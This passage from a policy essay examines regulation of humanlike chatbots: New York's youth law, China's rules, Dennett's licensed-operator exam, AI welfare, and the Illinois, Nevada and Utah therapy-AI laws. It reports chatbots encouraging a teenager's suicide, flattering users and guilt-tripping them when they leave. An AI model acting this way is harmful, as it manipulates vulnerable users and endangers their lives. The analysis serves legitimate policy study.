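Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped develop the bill, argues that the danger extends well beyond companion apps. Its *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes children who first use a chatbot for homework and later bring it personal matters. By then, it says, they are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The chatbot's constant availability and validation then speed up attachment, which can displace real relationships. This argument explains why the legislature covered general-purpose chatbots.

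*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that the group's survey found 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. One in three found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. Yanes also cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Many young people therefore use chatbots in ways the law addresses, but these figures do not show how many were harmed or whether a less humanlike chatbot would have harmed fewer.

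At the signing, Hochul read a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said the chatbot had been "actively encouraging him to end his own life". The case supports the clause on self-harm most directly. It supports the clauses on opinions and flattery only if the boy trusted the chatbot more because it seemed like a person. That is plausible, but a legislature could have banned chatbots from encouraging suicide without also restricting statements like "I think your essay is good".

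The legislature passed the bill unanimously, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supported it. Business groups opposed it. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta, said the law could make companies restrict minors' access to tutoring, homework help, coding assistants and career platforms. It also said the law's vague wording may violate the First Amendment's free speech protections (quoted in Stieber (2026), *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warned that minors might move to foreign or underground companion apps that ignore the law.

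The warning about tutoring is partly exaggerated. The law doesn't forbid homework help, and a chatbot can explain fractions without claiming to be alive. But the memory clause could do real damage. If a student told a tutoring program that she has dyslexia, the program could not use that fact the next week, because it concerns her health and comes from an earlier session. It is less certain whether her trouble with fractions counts as a "personal" matter. A cautious company might erase both facts or shut minors out, since a penalty could exceed the revenue from a young user.

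Some critics were responding to earlier drafts. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' association, objects to a ban on the words "I", "my" and "me" and to a right for injured users to sue, neither of which is in the signed law. But the memo's example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer" still applies, because the signed law kept the rule on opinions. So does its objection that a provider could be sued even if its chatbot announced "I am an AI" in every conversation. The Business Council wanted disclosure to be a defence, which would have turned much of the ban back into a notice rule.

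Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy, makes a narrower criticism. She told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The three replies support her criticism. The attorney general could settle many of these doubts through regulations, and would do best to start with "sorry" and "I think", since ordinary chatbots use them constantly.

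In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier ban on similar features after the technology industry objected that it would take away useful tools such as AI tutors, Newsday reported. In September 2026 he signed a law that bars emotionally manipulative behaviour but relies more on process than New York's ban does. Providers must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. Companies have more room to decide how a chatbot talks, so parents can be less certain about what their child will hear.

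### China's rules for humanlike services

China regulates humanlike chatbots for adults as well as children. Its rules on humanlike interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and some details may have changed before the rules took effect. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, so its scope was narrower than that of New York's law.

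The draft restricted how providers could use humanlike features. A provider could not manipulate users emotionally, or make it a design goal to replace their social lives or get them addicted. It also could not simulate an elderly user's relatives, and it needed a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. A chatbot's saying "I missed you" would not have been unlawful in itself, but it might have been if it were part of a scheme to keep someone from logging off.

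The draft also required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI and not a person. Providers had to repeat this in a pop-up at first use, at a new login and when a user showed signs of dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A reminder triggered by dependence would target heavy users, including those who visit often but briefly, whom New York's three-hour timer can miss. But heavy users may also be the isolated users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear a reminder could hurt.

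China and New York also make nearly opposite demands about users' emotions. A Chinese provider has to monitor a user's emotional state to detect dependence. New York forbids a chatbot to ask a minor about her emotions unprompted or to use what she said about her well-being on a previous day. New York's approach protects her privacy better, but it also makes it harder for a chatbot to detect that her well-being has been declining for a month.

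In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were to disable humanlike custom agents as the rules were about to take effect. Users can therefore lose humanlike agents even under a rule that permits them on certain conditions, if a company finds it easier to withdraw the agents than to meet the conditions.

### Two proposals for designers

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants companies to leave out many of these features voluntarily, for users of every age. In his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which would imitate consciousness so well that people believed it was conscious. He thought developers could build this by combining abilities that already existed or soon would, including fluent language, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims of subjective experience.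 He therefore proposed that AI should present itself only as AI and show as few signs of consciousness as possible, for example by not claiming to feel shame or jealousy.

Suleyman's main worry, unlike New York's, is that people who believe in a machine's inner life will campaign for its rights and welfare, and that this will distract society from people and animals. His proposal would remove "I missed you" even for an adult who enjoys it and isn't fooled by it, because the phrase would still help normalise the idea of a machine that feels. But several of the signs he lists are also useful. A chatbot needs memory to help with a project that lasts for weeks, for example. Suleyman wants to keep helpful companions, so designers would have to decide how much of each sign to keep.

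In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo offer a principle for that decision, which is that an artificial system should evoke emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status, meaning how much it matters for its own sake. A system can "overshoot" by evoking more concern than it deserves, or "undershoot" by evoking less. It can also evoke the wrong kind of emotion. If a robot could suffer but its makers designed it to look comical when damaged, people would laugh at it when they should pity it.

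Schwitzgebel and Sebo agree with Suleyman that "I missed you" overstates the inner life of a chatbot that feels nothing. They would disagree about a system that might have interests of its own. Suleyman would still want it to show as few signs of consciousness as possible, while Schwitzgebel and Sebo would object to a design that hid a morally important fact from users. New York's law takes Suleyman's position, since it describes every covered chatbot as "non-sentient". That is a reasonable assumption for today's homework helpers, but legislators would have to amend the law if the evidence changed.

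Emotional alignment is harder to write into a statute than a list of forbidden sentences. Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge that experts disagree about which systems could matter morally, and that designers must also respect users' freedom to respond as they like. Still, a company could already test part of it by asking users after a month whether they believe the chatbot has feelings and whether they feel guilty about leaving it. If many do, then even with a disclosure banner on the screen, the design overshoots.

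### When a ban is better than a disclosure

A disclosure helps when a user lacks a fact that would change what she does. If she already knows the fact and the feature works on her anyway, a ban has the advantage. Flattery may be such a case, since the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tried did little to change people's minds. Their experiment did not test 15-year-olds, and a ban would itself need testing, but a legislature that wants to reduce the effect of flattery has little reason to expect much from a disclosure.

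A ban also makes more sense when the feature does little for the user. Making a user feel guilty for saying goodbye mainly benefits the provider, and the user would lose almost nothing if the chatbot stopped doing it. But a user who mentions a bad day may have come for the comfort of a warm reply. New York's law treats both as emotional features to be removed or reworded, while Washington's law for minors focuses on the tactics chatbots use when a user tries to leave.

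Neither a ban nor a compulsory notice is clearly safer from legal challenge. A ban restricts what a chatbot may say, but companies also challenge notices that force them to say something. In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice sued to stop New York's warning labels for social media, arguing that the state was forcing its members to convey a "preferred message". A federal judge had blocked a similar Colorado law a year earlier, according to Stempel's *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*. An identity notice is easier to defend than a contested health warning because nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine, but a notice that it cannot feel would be more open to attack.

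A ban disadvantages users who want the feature and understand what it is. A New York teenager who feels safer confiding in a chatbot than in people could still do so, but the chatbot could not bring up her troubles the next day or tell her that it cared. Adults can keep these features by passing an age check, so for them the law works much like the opt-out that JCOTS suggested, except that they must first give up some privacy.

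The law may be hardest on users who are already attached to a chatbot, because it has no transition period for existing relationships. On 1 January, a companion that has called a 16-year-old its girlfriend for a year would have to stop, and could not use most of what she had told it when explaining why. This sudden change could be dangerous, as it was for some Replika users. Providers could reduce the shock by telling young users in December what will change and why, and by directing them to a person they can talk to.

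## Dennett's licensed operators, trained to be unsympathetic to AI

New York's ban changes the machine that a teenager talks to. Dennett's second proposal would change the person who works with the machine, and he had adults in consequential jobs in mind. Dennett thought AI systems were so powerful that even experts would have good reason to trust the machine's judgement over their own. He argued that people who profit from such tools should therefore make sure they know how to use them responsibly. His scheme takes up only a few sentences of the 2019 essay:

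1. The state licenses and bonds the operators of AI systems, much as it licenses pharmacists and crane operators.
2. Insurers, who would pay for operators' mistakes, press providers to search for weaknesses in their systems and reveal them.
3. Providers train operators to watch out for those weaknesses.
4. Candidates get no licence until they pass an "inverted Turing test" by finding a system's weaknesses.

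Dennett did not say which jobs would need a licence, who would set the exam or how large the bond should be. His two examples suggest he had in mind work where a mistake can kill somebody who had no say in how the job was done.

### How liability would reach the provider

A bond is a promise by a third party, called a surety, to pay people harmed when the bonded person fails in a duty. The surety pays up to a fixed sum and can then demand the money back from the bonded person, whereas an insurer normally bears the loss itself and covers it from premiums. A bond therefore protects the victim without relieving the operator of the cost. It also adds a second check on operators, because an operator whom no surety will back cannot work.

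Suppose an AI system checks a child's prescription for a pharmacist and approves a dose ten times too high. The pharmacist dispenses it, and the child falls ill. The parents claim against the pharmacist, and her surety or liability insurer pays. If the system was at fault, an insurer that has paid can usually take over her claim against the system's provider and sue to recover its money. It can also charge more to pharmacists who use that system, or refuse to cover them. Pharmacies would then stop buying the system, so the provider would have a commercial reason to find such flaws first.

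This chain could break in several places. The provider's contract may exclude liability, which would leave the insurer with a worthless claim. Insurers also need a record of losses to set a price, and a provider that replaces its model several times a year keeps making that record obsolete. Insurers may find it cheaper to exclude AI from their policies than to study it.

Revealing weaknesses could even protect the provider. In most American states, a drug manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. A provider could similarly argue that it met its duty by warning a trained and licensed operator. A very long list of weaknesses would then shift liability back to the operator, who could hardly remember it all. Dennett's penalties for companies that "overlooked" flaws would not help, since a company that lists a flaw has not overlooked it. Legislators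 would need to hold providers liable for flaws they could reasonably have fixed, whether or not they listed them.

### Putting the judge on trial

Dennett's version of the Turing test puts the judge "on trial". She already knows she is dealing with a machine, and she passes by spotting its weaknesses and the places where it overreaches its abilities.

Dennett wrote of the gaps "in a system", which suggests a separate licence for each system, much as pilots qualify for particular types of aircraft. Unlike an aircraft, a chatbot can change overnight when its provider updates the model, so operators might have to retake the exam after every major update. Otherwise they would watch for weaknesses the provider had already fixed and miss the new ones.

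Examiners also need to know which answers are wrong, and that becomes harder as systems surpass the experts who would write the answer key. Examiners could use old cases with known outcomes or plant errors in sound answers, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a system makes.

European critics of human oversight have proposed something similar. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that people should monitor AI only in uses where they have proved effective at preventing harm. He cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for testing, in each high-risk use, whether people can use good advice as well as correct or ignore bad advice. Dennett's exam covers only how people handle bad advice, so a candidate could pass it by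 distrusting everything.

### An exam with 100 answers

In a hypothetical exam, three candidates each read 100 answers from an AI system and flag the ones they think are flawed. Twenty of the answers are flawed and 80 are sound.

| Candidate | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | 4 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 20% | 2.5% | 1.1 |
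| Blanket sceptic | 18 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 90% | 75% | 0.6 |
| Discerning | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. The theory separates sensitivity (d', pronounced "d-prime"), which is how well someone tells flawed answers from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily she flags anything at all. A simple mark mixes the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends the theory for studying people who oversee AI.

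To calculate d', we convert both rates into z-scores and subtract:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A z-score is the point on a standard bell curve with a given share of the curve below it. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher rates and negative for lower ones. The discerning candidate's two z-scores are 0.84 and −1.28, so d' is 2.12. The blanket sceptic's are 1.28 and 0.67, for a d' of 0.61, and the trusting candidate's are −0.84 and −1.96, for a d' of 1.12. Someone who flagged answers at random would have a d' of about zero.

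The blanket sceptic would come first if the examiner counted only flaws found, but she is the worst of the three at telling flawed answers from sound ones. Counting every correct decision would not work well either, because a candidate who flagged nothing would get 80 right, compared with 82 for the trusting candidate and 88 for the discerning one.

Blanket scepticism can still be justified when a missed flaw would be disastrous. Compared with the discerning candidate, the sceptic catches two more flaws but rejects 52 more sound answers. Her approach therefore does less damage overall only if a missed flaw is more than 26 times as harmful as a wrongly rejected answer, which may be true of a lethal dose. But the discerning candidate could also become more suspicious and, on the theory's usual assumptions, catch 18 flaws while wrongly rejecting about 16 sound answers, compared with the sceptic's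 60.

The trusting candidate would gain much less from suspicion alone. If a course only made her flag more answers until she too caught 18 flaws, she would also reject about 45 sound answers. To do better, she would have to learn where this system goes wrong, for instance that it confuses two drugs with similar names. Such training can raise d', while training her to be unsympathetic may only make her flag more answers.

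*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) includes an example of blanket scepticism in an AI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of AI-generated portraits but correctly identified only 31.8% of the real photographs. Human observers scored 84.7% and 85.7%. Although the model caught more fakes, it was worse at distinguishing them from real photographs, with a d' of about 1.3 compared with 2.1 for the humans.

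How suspicious an operator should be depends on how good the system is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with the same theory. A general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the human, but can do harm when the human is more accurate. When they are about equally accurate, it is best to have no general tendency to accept or reject the advice. A fixed level of distrust learned in 2019 would therefore serve an operator less well as systems improved.

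The exam also contains far more errors than a good system would make at work. If only ten answers in 1,000 were flawed, the discerning operator would catch eight and wrongly flag 99, or about twelve false alarms for each flaw caught. She might soon start approving answers without checking them properly. Examiners could use a realistic share of flaws, but they would need thousands of answers to judge a candidate. Even with 20 flaws, a candidate who catches 80% in the long run would catch 13 or fewer in about one sitting out of twelve by chance alone.

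None of this shows that a course can produce discerning operators. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of overseer training as inconsistent.

### The "ugly talent"

Dennett expected the training to be demanding because the urge to credit an apparent agent with humanlike thought is "almost overpoweringly strong". He called the ability to resist treating an apparent person as a person "an ugly talent, reeking of racism or species-ism", and expected many people to find it morally repugnant to cultivate. He thought even the best operators would sometimes "befriend" their tools to ease their discomfort with the job.

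The comparison with racism concerns the skill of disregarding apparent suffering. Racists have often learned to look at a person who is plainly suffering and feel that it doesn't count. Dennett's operator would practise the same disregard on something he believed could not suffer. A nurse who spends her mornings ignoring a machine's pleas may be uncomfortable with how good she has become at it.

Replying in Conscious Entities to the "ugly talent" phrase, Hankins wrote, "I don't think it's going to be that bad." If people can tell chatbots from thinking beings as easily as he believed, operators don't need to be trained to be ruthless. But Dennett moved further from that view. In a passage of the 2023 essay that Schliesser quotes, he called the inclination to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

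If experts cannot help sympathising with humanlike AI, Dennett's proposal can work only if operators can feel that sympathy and still check the AI's answers properly. This seems possible. A customs officer may like a traveller and still search his bag because the procedure requires it.

The exam may also make it unnecessary for operators to be unsympathetic to AI. An operator can fail by believing that the system has feelings or by believing that its answer is right, and the exam tests only the second belief. The two beliefs don't always go together, and they didn't in the study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming. An operator who thanks the system and wonders whether it gets bored might therefore catch a lethal dose as reliably as an unsympathetic colleague. This might not hold if the system uses emotional language to defend its answer, for example by sounding hurt when a pharmacist questions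 a dose. Training could address that by having candidates reject wrong answers from a system that pleads with them.

### Who would need a licence

Licensing suits pharmacists better than people using AI at home. No state could examine its share of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users. The 100-answer exam would take each person more than three hours at two minutes per answer.

Mass licensing is plausible in principle, since most adults in rich countries hold a driving licence. But police can stop drivers on public roads, and careless drivers endanger strangers, whereas people use chatbots at home, mostly at their own risk. Enforcing a chatbot licence would mean monitoring private conversations. In the United States, requiring people to pass an exam before asking a chatbot questions would probably also violate their right to free speech.

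Dennett can reply that he was writing about people whose errors have "dire consequences". That limits the scheme to a manageable number of jobs, but it leaves out many of the people whom humanlike features harm, such as Mr Wongbandue, who used his AI companion without an operator.

Even at work, it would be difficult to enforce a licence for using the software, because a doctor without one could open a chatbot on her phone. The state could instead license the decision, by requiring anyone who dispenses drugs or diagnoses patients with the help of AI to have passed the flawed-answers test. Pharmacists and doctors already sit licensing exams, so a legislature could add the test to those. A new licence would matter more for work that usually needs none, such as screening job applicants, where a rejected applicant may never learn that a recruiter trusted a faulty score. Whether occupational licences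 improve the quality of work at all is disputed.

### Whether hardness spreads to people

Dennett's word "repugnant" recalls an old argument about animals. Immanuel Kant taught that people have no direct duties to animals, but he condemned a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. He thought cruelty to animals makes people hard towards one another. The University of Melbourne's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* applies this reasoning to robots, while accepting that it is hard to predict how robots will change us. It also describes people who felt sympathy for robots. Locals built a memorial to Steve, a security robot that "drowned" in a Washington fountain, and Japanese owners held Buddhist funerals for their robot dogs after Sony withdrew technical support.

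The crudest version of the argument does not apply to a licensed operator, because she would not abuse anything. Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* describes a danger much closer to her position. People may learn to treat AI systems as lacking consciousness while still feeling that the systems are conscious, and so become inured to the suffering they perceive in others. Dennett's training would ask operators to treat AI systems in much the same way.

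There is little evidence, and even less everyday guidance. In *Don't Kick the Robot*, Kate Darling (2023) recalls a man who asked her whether human resources should deal with a colleague who kept abusing the chatbot that helped new employees. "The truth is, we don't know," she writes.

Insulting a chatbot could make people kinder or crueller to one another. A man who shouts at a chatbot may have less anger left for his family, or he may get into the habit of shouting. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* calls these possibilities "relief" and "practice", and finds practice more likely on the evidence so far. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* also suggests that cooperation and selfishness towards bots carry over to dealings with people.

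*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* comes closest to testing the worry about operators. In two preregistered studies, participants worked on captions with the same AI model, which some of them believed was human. Those who knew it was AI were more demanding and showed less positive emotion. They then judged another supposed participant more harshly in an unrelated task, although the conversation had lasted less than three minutes. A separate group of 946 people found the captions from both conditions equally funny, so a difference in caption quality probably doesn't explain the harsher judgments.

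Just knowing that they were dealing with a machine changed how these people behaved. A licensed operator would know it all day, and her training would reinforce it. But the participants became demanding, and the researchers did not measure whether they became better at finding mistakes. An operator could reject a wrong answer in the tone she uses with a colleague. One harsh judgement minutes later is also weak evidence of a lasting change in character.

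Other experiments support Dennett. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found that people who saw a humanlike mind in a machine came to see actual people as less human. The machine's social and emotional abilities led people to attribute a mind to it, and they then saw machines and humans as more alike. According to LSE's summary, *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, people may start to treat other humans more like machines, as less deserving of care and respect. If that is right, an operator who refuses to see a person in the machine would be protecting her view of the people around her. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise also dehumanised others more. This is a correlation, so another trait could explain both tendencies.

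These results need not conflict. The harm in the caption studies came from being curt with something people knew was a machine, while the harm in Kim and McGill's studies came from seeing a mind in one. An operator could avoid both by staying courteous without attributing feelings to the machine.

Some evidence suggests the effects would be small for most people. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter tells participants to give somebody electric shocks. Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated it with a robot receiving the shocks in *Exploring the abuse of robots*. People had fewer concerns about hurting the robot than about hurting a person, so they distinguish between the two. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) concludes that it is unclear how behaviour towards AI assistants affects behaviour in real life.

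Many people nevertheless share Kant's intuition. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because of the effect on the rude person and on bystanders. A hospital that licensed its staff to be curt with machines might upset its patients even if the staff became no harsher toward people.

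Researchers could test the training by randomly assigning pharmacists to a course on finding the system's errors, or to the same course with added lessons in resisting its humanlike manner. They could then compare the two groups' d', which measures how well pharmacists distinguish the system's errors from its correct answers. They could also ask customers, who would not know which course the pharmacist had taken, how well the pharmacist treated them. If the added lessons did not raise d', there would be little reason to include them and risk making pharmacists treat customers worse.

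### Systems that might have interests

The hardest objection to the "ugly talent" is that the AI systems Dennett's operators are trained not to sympathize with might one day matter morally. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will matter morally by around 2035. A system could matter morally by being conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be that system, or by having a robust capacity to pursue its own goals. They do not claim that any system definitely has or will have either property.

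Long and colleagues describe two possible mistakes. If people credit machines with interests they lack, people may divert resources from humans and animals, or give machines legal and political power that the machines use against us. If people deny interests that machines have, they may harm those machines on an enormous scale, because a company can run many copies of a trained model.

They call the tendency behind the second mistake "anthropodenial", which means seeing nonhumans as lacking human traits they have. One cause is thinking about the mechanism that produces a behaviour, which Dennett himself had named the "mechanistic stance". Another is self-interest. For example, people who stop eating meat, even for reasons unrelated to ethics, become more likely to think that animals matter morally. Both would affect a licensed operator, because her course would teach her to think about the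 mechanism and her income would depend on using the machine. Her confidence that the machine has no interests would therefore be poor evidence that it has none.

The woman with the companion app would be no more reliable a judge, because her chatbot's design encourages her to see a mind in it. Long and colleagues suggest that people may attribute too much mind to digital companions and too little to other systems. Dennett's licence would apply mostly to those other systems, which aren't designed to be charming, so it could make people even more likely to underestimate them.

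Dennett argued that we should not build systems with interests. He wrote that there are plenty of natural conscious agents, and that tools "should not have feelings that could be hurt". He also doubted that an artificial agent could make a credible promise. He once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Such a contract is hard to enforce because prison is little punishment for a machine, and dismantling a machine does not kill it if somebody keeps a copy of its software. In Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, from June 2019, Dennett summarized his policy as "Smart tools, not artificial colleagues". He said that people can control tools but not colleagues, so politics and law should prevent the development of AI with fully human-level general intelligence.

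The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, in a chapter titled "Robots Should Be Slaves". She meant that robots should be servants that people own, and that designers should not build them to be persons. People decide what goals and desires a robot has, she argued, so they remain responsible for it. She also argued that treating a robot as a person takes time and concern away from human beings and lets its owners shift blame onto the machine. Long and colleagues cite her on that drawback. On her view, an operator who declines to sympathise with a robot wrongs nobody, provided that its makers have not built it to be a person.

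That condition is the weak point because developers might make conscious or agentic AI unintentionally while pursuing general intelligence. Long and colleagues call this the indirect path and distinguish it from a direct path, on which developers set out to make such AI. Dennett's and Bryson's proposals can forbid the direct path, but a developer on the indirect path might sincerely believe that it had built a tool. Hankins questions the policy for a different reason, and thinks conscious AI would be useful for boring, detailed work such as routine planning. But if such a system could be bored, giving it that work would raise a moral concern.

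Researchers disagree about how to treat an AI system when nobody can settle whether it is conscious or a person. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, says we face a catastrophic dilemma if a system might be a person or might fall far short of one, since treating it either way could be a grave mistake. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, holds that denying consciousness to a system that has it would be the worse mistake. He also doubts that experts will stay detached, because the next generation will have grown up with AI tutors and friends.

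*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the dilemma by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons and can split up. A society could then give an AI system some of the responsibilities in Dennett's contract puzzle without first deciding whether it is conscious, but the pharmacist would still not know whether her system can suffer.

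Dennett's philosophy makes his position harder to hold. Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* notes that he had argued against the possibility of "philosophical zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious humans but are not conscious. If no such being is possible, a machine indistinguishable from a conscious human would also be conscious, and an operator trained to ignore that would be making a terrible mistake. Present systems differ from humans in many observable ways, so Dennett could consistently call them tools. But his exam would not show when that had changed, because it tests for errors, which people make often and pocket calculators almost never make.

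A better scheme would teach operators that a system's plea is no reason to accept its answer, without teaching them that pleas mean nothing. Operators would report anything that troubled them to an assessor with no stake in the system's use. This fits the recommendation of Long and colleagues that companies assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency. It would also make the talent a little less ugly, since operators would not have to suppress doubts to keep their licences.

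### Frank Pasquale's alternative

Frank Pasquale, a law professor, also wants to keep skilled people in charge and humanlike machines in check, but he starts from the professions that already exist. Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, proposes four rules for the people who build robots and AI:

1. AI should help professionals do their work instead of taking their place.
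2. Machines should not be counterfeit humans.
3. They should not fuel arms races in which one side's gain is the other's loss.
4. People should always be able to find out who made a system, who controls it and who owns it.

The first rule rests on the value of meaningful work to workers and to the communities they help govern. Pasquale would let machines take over dangerous or degrading jobs, but he wants doctors, nurses and teachers to help design the tools they use. Brooklyn Law School's *Humanizing Automation* (2021), a review of the book, contrasts this with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. The reviewer objects that radiologists do much more than search for tumours.

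Dennett, like Pasquale, wanted humans to keep the important tasks. Pasquale would protect professionals' jobs because hospitals might do without them, while Dennett would test professionals because they might believe the machine. Each proposal addresses a weakness in the other. A radiologist who approves every reading from the machine satisfies Pasquale's first rule on paper but adds nothing to patient safety, and Dennett's exam could expose her. But Dennett's licence would protect nobody if hospitals could avoid it by letting the system decide alone.

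Pasquale's second rule would reduce the need for the "ugly talent" by giving operators less to resist. In hospitals, schools and police stations, he writes, there is "little to gain by embodying software in humanoid bodies, and plenty to lose". Dennett also wanted designers to remove the humanlike touches, but he did not expect that to be enough. People may still trust a plain text system too much if it writes fluent, confident English, so an operator would need to know its weaknesses even if it had no name, face or voice.

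The main defense of the second rule in the excerpt is a question about whether we want a world where people don't know if they are dealing with a human or a machine. An identity notice would address that worry. If the rule is meant to address only that worry, it has the same gap as Dennett's 2023 proposal and would not cover a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI but still says "I missed you".

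Pasquale's fourth rule would help Dennett's insurers. The insurer that has paid for the child's overdose must find out whose system approved the dose, which may be difficult when a pharmacy chain buys software from one company that runs on another company's model. If a label named everyone involved, the insurer would at least know whom to sue.

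## Illinois's law reserving therapy to licensed professionals

Illinois has done for psychotherapy roughly what Pasquale recommends, by giving an existing profession control over how AI is used in its work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, requires a licensed person to mediate between an AI system and anyone who seeks therapy in the state. It relies on licences the state already issued for other reasons.

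### What the act allows and forbids

The act forbids people and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists.

These professionals may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and tracking progress in anonymised data. The professional keeps "full responsibility" for everything the system produces. She may not let it do any of the following:

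- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress
- generate treatment plans or recommendations that she has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have had similar troubles, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending on the harm done.

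The act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, and therefore psychiatrists. Aldhalimi (2026) points out in *Governing AI for Mental Health* that a psychologist and a psychiatrist may treat the same patient with the same AI tool, but the psychologist faces greater liability. Read literally, the act would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, because only a "licensed professional" may conduct it. The legislature presumably did not intend this.

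### A therapist's notes, treatment plan and night messages

Suppose a therapist in Chicago wants AI to transcribe her sessions with a client and write her notes. The act allows this if she first tells him in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose, and he agrees in writing. He can withdraw his consent later. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement that mentions AI does not count as consent. This consent rule does not apply if she types her own summary after the session and asks AI to tidy it, because nobody recorded or transcribed the session.

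She then asks the AI to draft a treatment plan from the notes. This is lawful if she reviews and approves the draft, but the act does not define review, and she could approve the plan in ten seconds. If the system had listened to the recording and added that the client "sounds hopeless", her approval would not make that lawful, because the act bans AI from detecting emotions whether or not a professional checks the result.

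Suppose a client writes at 11.30 at night that he feels another attack coming, and an AI system replies, "That sounds frightening. Let's slow your breathing together." Illinois's act counts both the empathy and the coping strategy in this reply as therapeutic communication. The reply would be unlawful even if the client had consented and the system had disclosed that it was an AI. The act would allow the system to remind him of an appointment.

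The act is less clear about whether the AI could draft a comforting reply for the therapist to check and send in the morning. The AI would not be interacting with the client "directly", but the act permits AI to help only with tasks that "do not involve therapeutic communication", so a cautious therapist would write the reply herself.

If the client doesn't want to wait until morning, he could open ChatGPT and get much the same advice. The act probably doesn't cover that conversation, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists said they had patients who used chatbots as an additional mental health professional. For these patients, the Illinois rule removes the AI's reply only from the setting where a therapist might have read it the next day.

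### Nevada's ban and Utah's notices

Nevada restricts both AI companies and therapists. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), a company may not offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. The company also may not suggest that its system is a therapist or can provide such care. The state can seek up to $15,000 per violation. Because of the word "specifically", the first restriction probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, as in Illinois.

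Nevada law allows therapists and psychiatrists to use AI only for administrative work, such as organising notes. They must independently check the accuracy of any notes the system generates, and a licensing board can discipline them if they don't. The state must also publish advice for people seeking mental health care on using AI. That advice could include a list of AI's limits, but the law doesn't require one.

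Utah allows therapy chatbots and regulates them as consumer products. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a user first gets access, when the user returns after more than seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers may not sell users' health information or use what users type to target advertisements. Fines reach $2,500 per violation. If the woman with the companion app used a Utah therapy chatbot instead, her four days away would not trigger a new notice.

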